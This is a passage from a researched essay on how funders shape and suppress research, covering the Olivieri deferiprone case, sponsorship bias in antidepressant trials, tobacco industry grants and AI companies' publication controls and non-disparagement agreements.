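Dong obeyed her contract until the company relented, but Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, published despite her sponsor's threats. The fullest account of her case is *The Olivieri Report* (2001), an inquiry report published by the Canadian Association of University Teachers, which had earlier intervened on her side.

Olivieri was studying deferiprone, a pill for people with thalassaemia, an inherited anaemia. Their regular blood transfusions leave dangerous amounts of iron in the body. The standard drug for removing it required an infusion pump for 8 to 12 hours a day, so a pill would have made their lives much easier. Canada's public medical research funder turned down her application for a larger trial, and reviewers suggested she try its programme for projects with an industrial partner. Apotex, a Canadian drug company,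 agreed to sponsor the work in 1993.

The contract for the main trial let Apotex control the release of data until a year after the trial ended. A separate 1995 contract for a long-term trial had no such clause. Early in 1996, Olivieri saw signs in the long-term trial that the drug was losing its effect in some patients. Apotex disputed this, but the head of the hospital's ethics board told her to inform the patients. On 24 May 1996, four days after she submitted new consent forms, Apotex ended both trials and warned of legal action if she told patients or anyone else about the risk.

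Apotex was entitled to end the trials, but it had no contractual right to restrict data from the long-term trial, and nobody seems to have noticed this. The hospital did not get a written legal opinion until October 1997, and that covered only the other contract. The threats therefore worked partly because Olivieri and her advisers believed them.

She could speak out because the Canadian Medical Protective Association, a legal defence organisation for doctors, agreed in August 1996 to cover her if Apotex sued. She told Canada's drug regulator about the risk that month and presented her data at a conference in December. In early 1997 she found signs that the drug might worsen liver scarring, and she told her patients and the regulator despite further warnings.

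Apotex said it had a scientific disagreement with Olivieri and could not let patients receive information it thought wrong. An expert panel it convened favoured its reading of the data, although two of the four members later cast doubt on it. Apotex told regulators in 1998 that it had ended the trials because Olivieri had broken the protocols. The inquiry took no position on whether she had, but did not believe this was why the company had ended the trials. Apotex had given a different reason at the time, and had since used the same data to argue that the drug worked.

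CMAJ, a Canadian medical journal, reported that a review commissioned by the hospital in 1998 blamed Olivieri for not adequately protecting her patients. The CAUT inquiry rejected the review's findings because they relied on incorrect testimony, some of it from her co-investigator, Gideon Koren. Apotex had continued to fund Koren's research after ending the trials, and he later admitted sending anonymous letters that disparaged Olivieri.

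The FDA (2011) approved deferiprone for thalassaemia patients who had not responded well enough to other treatment, and more than 60 countries have approved it, according to Apotex's *Canadian scientists honored for role in breakthrough drug* (2017). Apotex may well have been right that the drug helped some people. But patients in a trial need to know about a suspected risk before anyone can prove it, because otherwise they cannot give informed consent to continue.

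The University of Toronto, where Olivieri taught, was negotiating a large donation from Apotex during the dispute. They agreed in principle on 30 million Canadian dollars in 1998 but put the donation on hold after the case became public. The inquiry found that neither the university nor the hospital gave Olivieri effective support until early 1999. It did not show that the donation was the reason, but it warned that administrators negotiating with a donor may find it hard to stay objective about that donor's dispute with a researcher.

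The formula for the cost of speaking out includes only lost funding, so it understates what Dong and Olivieri risked. A grantee who loses her grant can look for another, but she could owe more in damages from a lawsuit than the grant was worth. Backing from an employer or insurer therefore mattered more to them than the chance of finding another sponsor.

Other doctors who reported harmful side effects got mixed reactions from academics. *Caveat Medicus* draws on interviews with doctors who had published such reports about cancer treatment. Six described academic colleagues as supportive, four as unfavourable and two as neutral. Two said that senior academics had told them in job interviews not to pursue this kind of work. Doctors can therefore have reason to keep quiet even when no company threatens them.

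### Do company-funded trials reach different results?

Researchers usually measure sponsorship bias by comparing many company-funded trials with trials funded in other ways. Andreas Lundh and colleagues did this in 2017 for Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence. They found that company-funded studies were about 1.27 times as likely as others to report that a treatment worked. If 50 out of 100 independent studies favoured the treatment, about 64 out of 100 company-funded ones would. Their review covered 75 studies that compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

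Not all studies find a link between industry sponsorship and positive outcomes. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists 11 studies of surgical research, of which five found a link and six did not.

A ratio of 1.27 may also have an innocent explanation. Companies know their own drugs well and may pay to test only the promising ones, in which case honest trials would favour the sponsor more often. Or they may compare their drugs with weak competitors, which would produce the same pattern without changing any data.

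Different funders have often tested the same pair of drugs, which let Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, separate the effect of the sponsor from the choice of drug. For example, Wyeth, the maker of the antidepressant Effexor, funded 14 trials comparing it with Prozac, and Effexor came out ahead in 12. It came out ahead in only one of three trials with other funding. Since every trial compared the same two drugs, neither the quality of Effexor nor the choice of competitor can explain the difference.

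Oostrom applied this method to 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. She measured how much better each drug did than the others in its trial, and whether that lead was larger when the drug's maker was involved. In trials of the antidepressant paroxetine sponsored by its maker, 47% of patients on the drug improved, compared with 31% on a placebo, a lead of 16 percentage points. In trials without its maker's involvement, the figures were 25% and 23%, a lead of two points. The estimated effect of sponsorship on the comparison between paroxetine and placebo is therefore 14 points.

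Patients in one trial may improve more than those in another whatever they take, perhaps because they were less ill to begin with. This raises the results for the drug and the placebo alike, so it largely cancels out when Oostrom subtracts one from the other to get the drug's lead.

Across all the pairs, a drug appeared 49% more effective, relative to the other treatments in its trial, when its maker was involved. Oostrom found a larger effect, 83%, in comparisons between industry-funded trials alone, where rival companies had opposite interests in the same pair of drugs.

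Oostrom's design assumes that trials of the same pair of treatments are otherwise equally good tests. Companies tend to run their trials earlier in a drug's life than other funders do, and early results may be unusually good by luck. When Oostrom allowed for the time since approval, the effect of funding fell by about a sixth. Trials with different funders were also similar in length, dose and types of patients, but sponsors might have influenced features that she could not observe.

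Most of the data came from antidepressants, and the estimated effect for antipsychotics alone was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Doctors judge both kinds of drug by rating patients' symptoms, so the 49% may not apply to trials that count deaths or heart attacks.

### How bias enters without fraud

A company can get a favourable result without falsifying anything by choosing what to compare its drug with, which is a form of agenda steering. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared the drug with a placebo, another of the company's own drugs or a different dose of the same drug. Such trials can show that a drug works, but not whether a rival's drug works better. Oostrom also found that sponsors chose weaker competitors. Her main estimate leaves out whatever companies gain from this choice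 because it compares only trials of the same pair of drugs.

Companies can also leave unfavourable trials unpublished. Outsiders seldom see all of a company's results, but companies seeking approval for a new drug must give the FDA the results of all their mid-stage and late-stage trials. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with what journals had published. In the published papers, 94% of the trials appeared positive, but the FDA considered only 51% positive.

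Part of the gap came from trials with no published results, which made up 23 of the 74 according to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*. Their share ranged from none for fluoxetine (Prozac) to two thirds for bupropion, so a doctor comparing the drugs from journals would have been misled more about some than about others.

The rest of the gap came from papers that presented unsuccessful trials as successes. A trial may measure several outcomes, such as different symptom scores, and any of them may look good by chance. If a drug fails on the outcome the researchers chose in advance, they can lead with one on which it did better. The numbers can be accurate, and a reader without the original protocol will not know that the main outcome changed.

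Authors can also change how they analyse the data. Neither of two trials of the antidepressant desvenlafaxine found a significant benefit, but a single paper combined them and used a different method of handling patients who dropped out. The combined result was significant and appeared in the abstract, which most readers see first. The separate results did not appear until the fifth page of the results section.

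Favourable wording can make even a well-designed trial's conclusions misleading. The 2012 edition of the Cochrane review found that industry-funded and independent trials did not differ in their risk of bias, which is rated on features such as how researchers assign patients to treatments. Their results still differed, possibly because some company-funded papers drew conclusions their data did not justify, which a reviewer who checked only the methods would miss.

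When Oostrom added unpublished trials to her data, the advantage of sponsored drugs shrank, and she concluded that publication bias explained most of that advantage. This suggests that much of the sponsorship bias in psychiatric drug trials is suppression as defined earlier, even if no company threatened a researcher.

### What reduced the bias

The main remedy was to make companies disclose a trial before they know its result. Organisers register a trial by describing it and naming its main outcome in a public database. If they later publish nothing, or emphasise another outcome, anyone can find out. In 2004 a group of leading medical journals announced that they would publish a trial only if researchers had registered it in advance. The requirement took effect in 2005, and registrations rose by 73% within five months. A 2007 US law made registration compulsory for many trials and required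 companies to post basic results.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison with the FDA's files for four newer antidepressants. They counted a trial as faithfully reported if a journal article gave the same result as the agency on whether the drug had worked. The benefit in the table is the drug's advantage over a placebo, measured in standard deviations of patients' scores.

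| | Older drugs (approved 1987–2002) | Newer drugs (approved 2008–2013) |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the FDA's files | 74 | 30 |
| Trials without a positive result that journals reported faithfully | 11% | 47% |
| Average benefit according to the FDA's files | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Average benefit according to journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

Journal articles exaggerated the benefit of the older drugs by about a third and of the newer ones by about a fifth. Turner and colleagues found no reporting bias for the two newest drugs. But across all the newer drugs, eight of the 15 trials without a positive result were still either unpublished or reported misleadingly, while all 15 positive trials were published as positive. The newer group included only four drugs, and five of its six unpublished trials tested vilazodone.

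Oostrom's data also suggest this. The effect of sponsorship was smaller after the journals introduced their rule, and smaller for registered trials than for unregistered ones. But only about 12% of the trials in her sample were ever registered, and companies that register a trial may be more careful in other ways.

Neither study can prove that registration caused the improvement. Antidepressant makers also faced lawsuits and bad publicity over hidden trials during these years, and Turner and colleagues accept that reporting might have improved without the new rules. The rules were poorly enforced, with more than $5 billion in potential fines uncollected, and many journals kept publishing trials that researchers had registered late or not at all.

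The FDA's files are a stronger check than registration because the agency receives the plans before the trials begin and the results whether or not they favor the drug. These files allowed Turner and colleagues to measure the bias. But they cover the trials that companies run to get a drug approved, and may miss later ones designed mainly to promote it.

Registration also leaves companies free to choose the question. A company can register a trial that compares its drug with a weak competitor, report every result faithfully and still tell doctors little about which drug to prescribe. This may be one reason why industry sponsorship is still associated with favourable results. A study of 600 of the most-cited trials published after 2018 found that 68% had industry funding and that industry-sponsored trials typically favoured the sponsor, according to Scimex's *Industry funding common in recent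 influential clinical trials*. The researchers cautioned that this did not necessarily prove bias.

Universities can refuse to sign contracts that give sponsors a veto over publication. Kasenda and colleagues cite a 2004 survey in which about 85% of 107 American medical schools said they would not let a sponsor revise papers or decide whether to publish. The University of Toronto announced in 2001 that it would no longer allow clauses that could stop researchers from disclosing risks to patients. Such rules work best when most universities adopt them, since a company that wants a veto can otherwise take its trial elsewhere.

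AI safety seems to have nothing like the FDA's files, where an outsider could look up every study a funder paid for and compare it with what was published. The public grant lists of philanthropic funders come closest, since someone could check which listed projects never produced a paper. This would miss projects that changed their question, and it would not show whether an unpublished project had failed or its results had been held back. Researchers could close part of the gap by registering their planned experiments, and funders could make this a condition of a grant. Some journals in other fields go further and accept papers based on their question and methods, before anyone has run the study. AI companies' own research would be harder to check, since outsiders have no full list of the studies the companies start, and the companies' contracts can limit what their researchers publish.

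## How did the tobacco industry use research funding?

American cigarette companies spent more than forty years paying for medical research that largely avoided their products, whereas drug companies mostly pay for research on their own. The cigarette companies left most of the scientists free to publish and still benefited from the funding.

In 1953 a scientific paper linked smoking to cancer. John Hill, who ran the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, convinced the tobacco companies' chief executives that they would do better to support science than to shun it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. In 1954 they founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which became the Council for Tobacco Research (CTR) in 1964. Hill & Knowlton ran the committee for its first few years. The firm wrote in a 1954 memo that the purpose of any activity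 at that stage "should be reassurance of the public".

### The scientists' grants and the lawyers' grants

CTR ran its ordinary grants much like other respectable funders. Science's *Tobacco Money Lights Up a Debate* (1996) reported that a board of prominent scientists reviewed the applications, and that CTR promised grantees complete scientific freedom and encouraged them to publish. By 1994 it had given 1,038 researchers more than $243 million. Much of this money paid for basic research on cancer genes, cell receptors and immunology that had little obvious connection to the health effects of smoking.

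The scientists involved defended the arrangement. Manfred Karnovsky, a Harvard biochemist who served on the board for ten years, said he had never come under undue pressure. The virologist Peter Vogt, another member, thought the board was as clean as any NIH review panel. The board also favoured young researchers, who were struggling to get federal grants. Harold Varmus, who later won a Nobel Prize and ran the NIH, took CTR money in the 1980s because his laboratory was deeply in debt.

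The companies and their lawyers chose a smaller set of grants themselves. Between 1966 and 1991, CTR paid about $18 million for 139 of these "special projects", which did not go through the board. That equals about 7% of what CTR had given researchers by 1994. The lawyers also helped design the studies and spread the results, according to pharmacologist Lisa Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*. An earlier analysis of leaked company files, *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), concluded that scientific merit played little part in choosing projects.

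H. Lee Sarokin, a federal judge who read some of the files for a smoker's lawsuit, wrote in 1992 that CTR's ordinary grants generally had nothing to do with the main health questions, while the special projects dealt directly with the dangers of smoking. He concluded that the companies gave the sensitive work to lawyers so they could claim legal privilege over any damaging results.

A sister organisation, the Center for Indoor Air Research, divided its work in a similar way. Three cigarette companies founded it in 1988, when debate had shifted to second-hand smoke. Between 1989 and 1993 it awarded $11.2 million to projects reviewed by scientists, 70% of which studied indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke. It awarded another $4.0 million to projects reviewed by tobacco executives, almost two thirds of which studied second-hand smoke. Most of the projects reviewed by executives measured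 how much smoke people breathed in rather than its effects on their health, which suited the companies' argument that exposure was too low to matter.

Researchers did not always know which kind of grant they had. Theodor Sterling, a Canadian epidemiologist, received $5.8 million in special-project money, more than anyone else, and published criticisms of the statistics linking smoking to disease. He insisted that his work was independent and that until recently he'd had "no idea" lawyers were involved. If so, the lawyers did not need to pressure him, because they could keep paying a scientist whose doubts were useful to them. Someone in Sterling's position could not have detected this kind of selection by looking for interference in his own work.

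### What the companies got for the money

Evidence of the companies' motives comes from their own files, which whistleblowers began to leak in the mid-1990s. A 1998 settlement with 46 states released millions more pages and dissolved CTR. In a 1978 memo, Ernest Pepples, the top lawyer at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, described CTR as originally a public relations effort. He wrote that the special projects were partly meant to find scientists and doctors "who might serve as industry witnesses".

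The ordinary grants improved the companies' reputations. In 1990, after fifth-graders at a New York school wrote to R.J. Reynolds about the dangers of smoking, the company sent their principal a letter claiming that scientists did not know what caused the diseases linked to smoking. It cited CTR as proof of its sincerity. In a Mississippi trial the same year, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools that CTR had supported. A committee at Massachusetts General Hospital concluded in 1994 that CTR had not interfered directly in the scientists' research but had "exploited their reputations", and the hospital stopped its researchers from taking the money.

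James Glenn, CTR's president, told Congress that year that the organization's origins were "ancient history" and that it had had no public relations function since he joined in 1987. He argued that basic research was the best way to understand the diseases statistically associated with smoking. Some of the research was certainly valuable. But Glenn also testified that nobody had shown that smoking itself causes any disease. He named three Nobel laureates as former grantees, one of whom, Baruj Benacerraf, denied that there was any evidence he had personally received CTR money.

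Grantees could publish findings the companies disliked. In 1979 Gary Friedman, an epidemiologist in California, used CTR money to show that smokers had more heart disease than non-smokers. CTR did not try to stop the paper, but it issued a press release stressing that he had not shown cause and effect. Friedman thought the release inappropriate, though he rejected a critic's claim that CTR had "trashed" him. He said he would find it hard to take the council's money again, so even this mild response may have discouraged an independent-minded researcher from applying again.

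The companies were less tolerant in research they controlled themselves. Philip Morris bought a laboratory in Germany in 1970, and its American executives decided which findings to release. They suppressed evidence that the smoke drifting from a lit cigarette is more toxic than the smoke a smoker inhales. An outsider could not have guessed this from CTR's generous terms.

There is little sign that CTR's grantees feared it, but some tobacco companies did punish opponents. Imperial Tobacco stopped sponsoring a University of Toronto law conference after students there helped bring charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor. In the 1990s, Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds worked with politicians to cut off federal funding for Stanton Glantz, a cardiologist and prominent critic. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) describes both cases. By then, researchers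 could also be penalized for accepting tobacco money. Two lung journals announced in 1995 that they would no longer consider industry-funded papers, and the editors of the British Medical Journal called the policy a threat to science.

### The 106 reviews of passive smoking

In 1998, Barnes and Bero tested whether reviews of the health effects of passive smoking reached different conclusions when their authors had ties to the tobacco industry. They collected 106 review articles. Because each one summarized other people's research, differences in laboratory results could not easily explain why the reviews disagreed. They rated each article's quality and recorded its conclusion, topic and year, whether it had been peer reviewed, and whether its author had industry ties.

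Only an author's ties to the tobacco industry predicted whether a review would conclude that passive smoking was harmless. After allowing for the other factors, the odds of that conclusion (the chance of reaching it divided by the chance of not reaching it) were 88.4 times as high for industry-affiliated reviews as for independent ones. If one in ten independent reviews found no harm, for example, about nine in ten industry-affiliated reviews would have. The sample was small, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 16 to 477. Even at 16, the figure in the example would be about two in three.

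Chance is an implausible explanation for a gap this large. It is also hard to treat the two sets of reviews as equally reasonable readings of the evidence, because by 1986 both the US Surgeon General and the National Academy of Sciences had concluded that second-hand smoke causes disease. But the study cannot show whether the money changed anyone's mind. Philip Morris looked for European scientists with no previous tobacco connections who might testify for it, so some authors probably doubted the harm before they had any ties to the industry. The study is also too small to rule out an effect of the reviews' quality, since its estimate of that effect was very uncertain.

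The result also applies only to research on the companies' own product. It does not show whether CTR's money biased a grantee's paper on cancer genes, and there is no obvious reason why it would have.

### Sugar and soft drinks

Other industries have steered research in similar ways, and the sugar industry did so before the cigarette makers. Sugar companies formed the Sugar Research Foundation in 1943 to pay for research that supported their position. The tobacco committee hired the foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett, in 1954, according to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*.

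The same history describes how the federal dental research institute planned a programme against tooth decay, launched in 1971. The institute's leaders were willing to deal with the sugar industry during the planning, and the programme concentrated on reducing the harm from sugar. Meanwhile, the National Cancer Institute was trying to develop a less dangerous cigarette. Its planning committee included tobacco companies because they knew the product and would have to make any safer version. A public agency can therefore end up with an agenda that suits an industry without taking the industry's money, although the overlap alone does not prove that the industry shaped the agenda.

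*The 'snowball effect'*, a study of alcohol industry funding, reports that a 2018 review by Fabbri and colleagues found that company sponsorship can move whole fields towards topics that serve commercial interests rather than public health. Researchers seemed somewhat aware of this risk. However, *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* cites several studies that found no significant skew in academic agendas from commercial ties.

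In their 2025 paper on technology research, Bak-Coleman and colleagues use the term "industrial distraction" for the strategy of using real and even important research to draw attention to other causes of a harm. Food research provides one of the clearer examples. Coca-Cola has funded extensive work on the link between inactivity and obesity. Fabbri's separate study of projects sponsored by Coca-Cola and Mars found an emphasis on inactivity. *A Meta-Epidemiological Study of Positive Results in Clinical Nutrition Research* reports that Fabbri's study concluded the companies' funding appeared to skew the evidence towards solutions that suited them.

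### Are technology companies doing the same?

Abdalla and Abdalla compared the tobacco companies' record with technology companies' funding of universities, and argued that both industries increased their academic funding when public opinion turned against them and they faced the threat of regulation. They examined the published CVs of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 149 whose funding they could determine, 77 (52%) had at some point received money from a large technology company. Among the 33 who had written about the ethics of AI, 19 (58%) had received such money.

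These figures show how common the ties were, but Abdalla and Abdalla did not test whether funded professors reached different conclusions. They counted one award early in a career the same as continuous support, and nearly half of the 267 professors had published too little information to be classified. Their data give no sign that companies singled out ethicists, since the share with company money was also 58% among professors who worked on AI of any kind.

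Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledged that they could not prove technology companies intended to influence academia, because no lawsuit had forced those companies to release internal documents, as lawsuits had with tobacco companies. They argued that funding can change research without anyone intending it.

*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles in Science, Nature, PNAS and related journals. It found that 49% had authors who had recently worked for Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, received money from them, or written papers with their employees. Only 20% of the articles disclosed such a tie anywhere in the text. Among 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had one that the journals' rules appeared to cover.

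Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had company ties, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the total years of company funding and collaboration. But authors with many papers in these journals almost always had ties. About a third of the academic editors who handled the articles also had them.

Company ties also varied by topic. They were more common than average in articles on why people share misinformation and less common in articles on how platforms work. This pattern is consistent with distraction, since it focuses attention on users' behaviour. It could also arise if companies chose researchers who already studied users, or if research on users depended more on the companies' cooperation. Bak-Coleman and colleagues could not separate these explanations. They counted a co-authored paper as a tie even if no money was involved. They also withheld their data to protect the people in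 it, so others cannot easily check the count.

Their 2025 paper, which also covers AI, illustrates how a study's design can favour a company. Meta's researchers used a lenient test of statistical significance to measure whether Facebook improved well-being. A later collaboration on the 2020 election used a stricter test, under which an apparent 2.6% fall in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform no longer counted as significant. But a stricter test is good practice when a study measures many outcomes, so the difference does not show that anyone chose the stricter test to hide a harm.

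Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledged several weaknesses in their tobacco analogy. Most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and it is much harder to show that a recommendation algorithm damages democracy than that cigarettes kill. Researchers also often need a company's data to study its products, so they may need ties to the company to do critical work at all. Abdalla and Abdalla admitted that they chose tobacco partly to provoke a "negative gut reaction" in colleagues who did not see company money as a problem. The comparison may have got those colleagues' attention, but it also invites readers to assume a motive that the evidence has not established.

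### Influence without conditions

CTR's ordinary grants are a closer comparison for philanthropic funders than its special projects. Grantees could publish all their findings and truthfully report that nobody had interfered, yet the programme as a whole still steered scientists away from smoking. Freedom to publish protects results, but it does not show whether a funder has narrowed the questions being studied. Checking that requires comparing the funder's stated aims with the research it pays for. CTR said it sponsored research into "tobacco use and health", so the scarcity of grants on smoking was evidence that it had narrowed the questions.

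Cigarette companies profited from public doubt about whether smoking was harmful, while a foundation that wants to prevent an AI catastrophe has good reason to want the right answer. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* notes that the evidence of bias is strongest for commercial sponsorship and researchers' own financial interests. Suppressed results and slanted study designs should therefore be rarer among philanthropic grantees, except perhaps where a donor's investments in AI companies are at stake.

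Funders can steer research without a bad motive. A foundation that sincerely thinks a question is unimportant will leave it unfunded, just as a cynical company would. AI safety researchers have fewer alternative funders than smoking researchers, who could turn to government agencies and cancer charities. Those alternatives are partly why the evidence on smoking kept growing, and why tobacco companies had reason to target Glantz's federal funding.

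## How much do AI companies control the safety research they pay for?

Tobacco companies left most of the scientists they funded free to publish. AI companies keep more control over their own researchers, who usually need approval to publish a paper. A company can therefore change or stop an unwelcome paper without threatening anybody's funding. Outside researchers don't need this approval for most of their work, but they can study unreleased models and internal records only with the company's permission and on its terms.

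### Google's "sensitive topics"

Google's standard review of its scientists' papers looked for problems such as disclosed trade secrets. In 2020 the company added a stage that also required researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before working on certain subjects, according to Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020), which drew on internal messages and interviews with staff. Insurance Journal's reprint of the report, *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020), lists subjects including bias in Google's own services, the oil industry, China, insurance, self-driving vehicles and systems that recommend content.

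Reuters found that Google had asked authors to be less negative about its technology in at least three papers. One was about recommendation systems like the one YouTube uses. Shortly before publication, a senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they should not hide from the real challenges. The draft that Reuters saw listed concerns about disinformation, discriminatory results and political polarisation. The published version said instead that such systems could promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content.

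In the second paper, the authors softened a reference to mistakes by Google Translate. The third showed that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material. Its authors exchanged more than 100 emails with reviewers and removed a passage on how this might break copyright or European privacy law. A company's lawyers have an understandable reason to object when its own scientists suggest in print that it may be breaking the law. The change to the recommendation paper is harder to defend, because it replaced a warning about the technology with an endorsement.

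Google declined to comment on the report. Jeff Dean, who ran its AI research, said that month that its researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the past year, among more than 1,000 projects. A journalist learned of three altered papers, which would be a tiny share of that output, but nobody outside Google knows how many other authors quietly accepted similar changes or avoided the listed subjects.

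### Timnit Gebru's paper

In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who together led Google's Ethical AI team, wrote a paper on the risks of large language models with Google colleagues and two University of Washington academics. Gebru submitted it for internal review on 7 October, and Google approved it the next day, according to Vice. In November, managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names.

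Gebru asked who had objected and why, and said she would agree a leaving date if Google did not meet her conditions. She also emailed colleagues to complain of "silencing in the most fundamental way possible", VentureBeat reported. Google then told her it accepted her resignation, but Gebru said she had been fired. Megan Kacholia, a manager, wrote that Gebru should leave sooner than she had proposed because her email to colleagues was inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager, according to Silicon UK's *Google Fires AI Researcher Timnit Gebru*.

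Dean defended the decision in an email to staff. He said the authors had given one day's notice instead of the required two weeks, and that somebody had approved the paper before the reviewers had finished. The reviewers thought it "didn't meet our bar for publication" because it ignored research showing that some of the problems had been partly solved (Fortune, 2020). A group of Google employees replied with data on earlier reviews to argue that the company did not normally enforce the two-week rule.

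Dean's reviewers may have been right that the paper overlooked relevant work, which is a common complaint in peer review. But a journal would normally ask the authors to add the missing research, whereas Google told its staff to withdraw. The paper passed a conference's peer review and appeared in March 2021 as *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Google could not have stopped it entirely, because the two academics did not work there.

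In February 2021 Dean apologised to staff for how he had handled Gebru's exit, according to NDTV. That month Google also dismissed Mitchell, saying she had broken its rules on confidential files. Samy Bengio, who had managed both women, resigned in April (Grant, Eidelson and Bass, 2021, *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group*). The team had lost both its leaders and their manager in about four months, so its remaining members had good reason to be careful about criticising Google's products, though there is no survey of how many were.

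### Keeping research from rivals

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google's main AI laboratory, DeepMind, had made it harder for staff to publish. It cited seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, now had to wait six months before publication. Researchers also often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing, according to an extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025).

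The main purpose of Google DeepMind's new publication policies was to stop competitors from benefiting from its research. That motive differs from protecting Google's image, but the two can overlap. Researchers said DeepMind had held back work that showed Google's models performing worse than others, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Google DeepMind said the policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. A person close to the company told the Financial Times that it did not block papers on security flaws.

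Six months is a long delay in this field because a company may have replaced its best model by then. A safety finding about the old model would then come too late for many of the people who had used it.

The timing of official safety reports has also caused disputes. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety pledges because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety report (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google said it was keeping its commitments.

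DeepMind's researchers can leave more easily than a nonprofit can replace its main funder. About 60% of those who left in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, according to figures in Fortune (2026) from Zeki, a firm that tracks where AI specialists work. Zeki's researchers suggested that the tighter rules had made DeepMind less attractive, though higher pay elsewhere may explain many of the moves. These researchers have a high r, the share of lost income a person could replace, in the formula for the cost of speaking out. But all three companies can also review what their staff publish, so moving protects a researcher's salary more than her freedom to publish.

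### OpenAI's economists

Wired's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on how AI might harm the economy. Four anonymous sources said this had contributed to the departure of at least two members of its economic research team, including Tom Cunningham, who left in September 2025. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, he described a tension between doing serious research and working as the company's "de facto advocacy arm" in a farewell message to colleagues.

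Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered in an internal message that the company should act as a responsible leader and "take agency for the outcomes" of its technology. He thought a company that brings AI into the world should offer solutions as well as publish research on problems. According to Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, OpenAI told Wired that it had hired a chief economist and widened the team's scope.

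Both accounts could be accurate, because a bigger team can publish more about how people use AI and less about who loses work to it. Wired's sources did not identify a finished paper that OpenAI had blocked, so the evidence fits OpenAI steering what its researchers study better than it fits OpenAI suppressing their results. That evidence comes mostly from people who had fallen out with the company or would not give their names.

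### Contracts that outlast the job

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements that placed lifelong restrictions on what they could say. Kelsey Piper of Vox obtained one after Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left, refused to sign. According to the passage quoted in Willison (2024), it forbade former employees to criticise OpenAI or admit that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the agreement, could lose shares they had already earned, often worth millions of dollars.

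Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's shares and would not do so. But Gizmodo reported that he and Kwon had signed documents containing provisions that allowed it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI wrote to former employees on 23 May that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed the agreement. OpenAI also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard paperwork and released former employees from it unless it also bound the company, according to Quartz.

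OpenAI's threat could deter people from criticizing the company even if it never meant to follow through, because they couldn't know that when they signed. The threat also weakened the protection that a strong job market usually gives company staff. An employee who joins a rival can replace her salary, but not shares that her old employer has cancelled. Since the agreement itself was secret, outsiders could mistake the signers' silence for satisfaction with the company.

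Some of these former employees had jobs in which the public relied on them to judge OpenAI. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, which readers corrected after publication, listed former staff who might be bound by the clause. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, said OpenAI had recently released her from it. Several others on the list, including METR's head of policy, said they had never signed it, so a former employee's silence did not prove that they were bound.

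Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and publicly warned that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. He called the company's culture "broken", Digital Market Reports wrote. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to.

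Robinson's job makes him an unusually good witness on safety reporting. But a broken culture could mean anything from rushed deadlines to altered findings, so his remark alone doesn't show that OpenAI changed what it told the public in its reports. Some employees also spoke bluntly without leaving. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, though he judged the company's current models to be low-risk.

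### Who paid for FrontierMath

AI companies also pay for outside research through grants and commissions. OpenAI, for example, paid for FrontierMath, a set of several hundred original mathematics problems that the nonprofit research group Epoch AI released in November 2024 to measure how well AI models reason. More than 60 mathematicians wrote problems for it. Epoch first disclosed OpenAI's funding on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems. Earlier models had solved about 2%.

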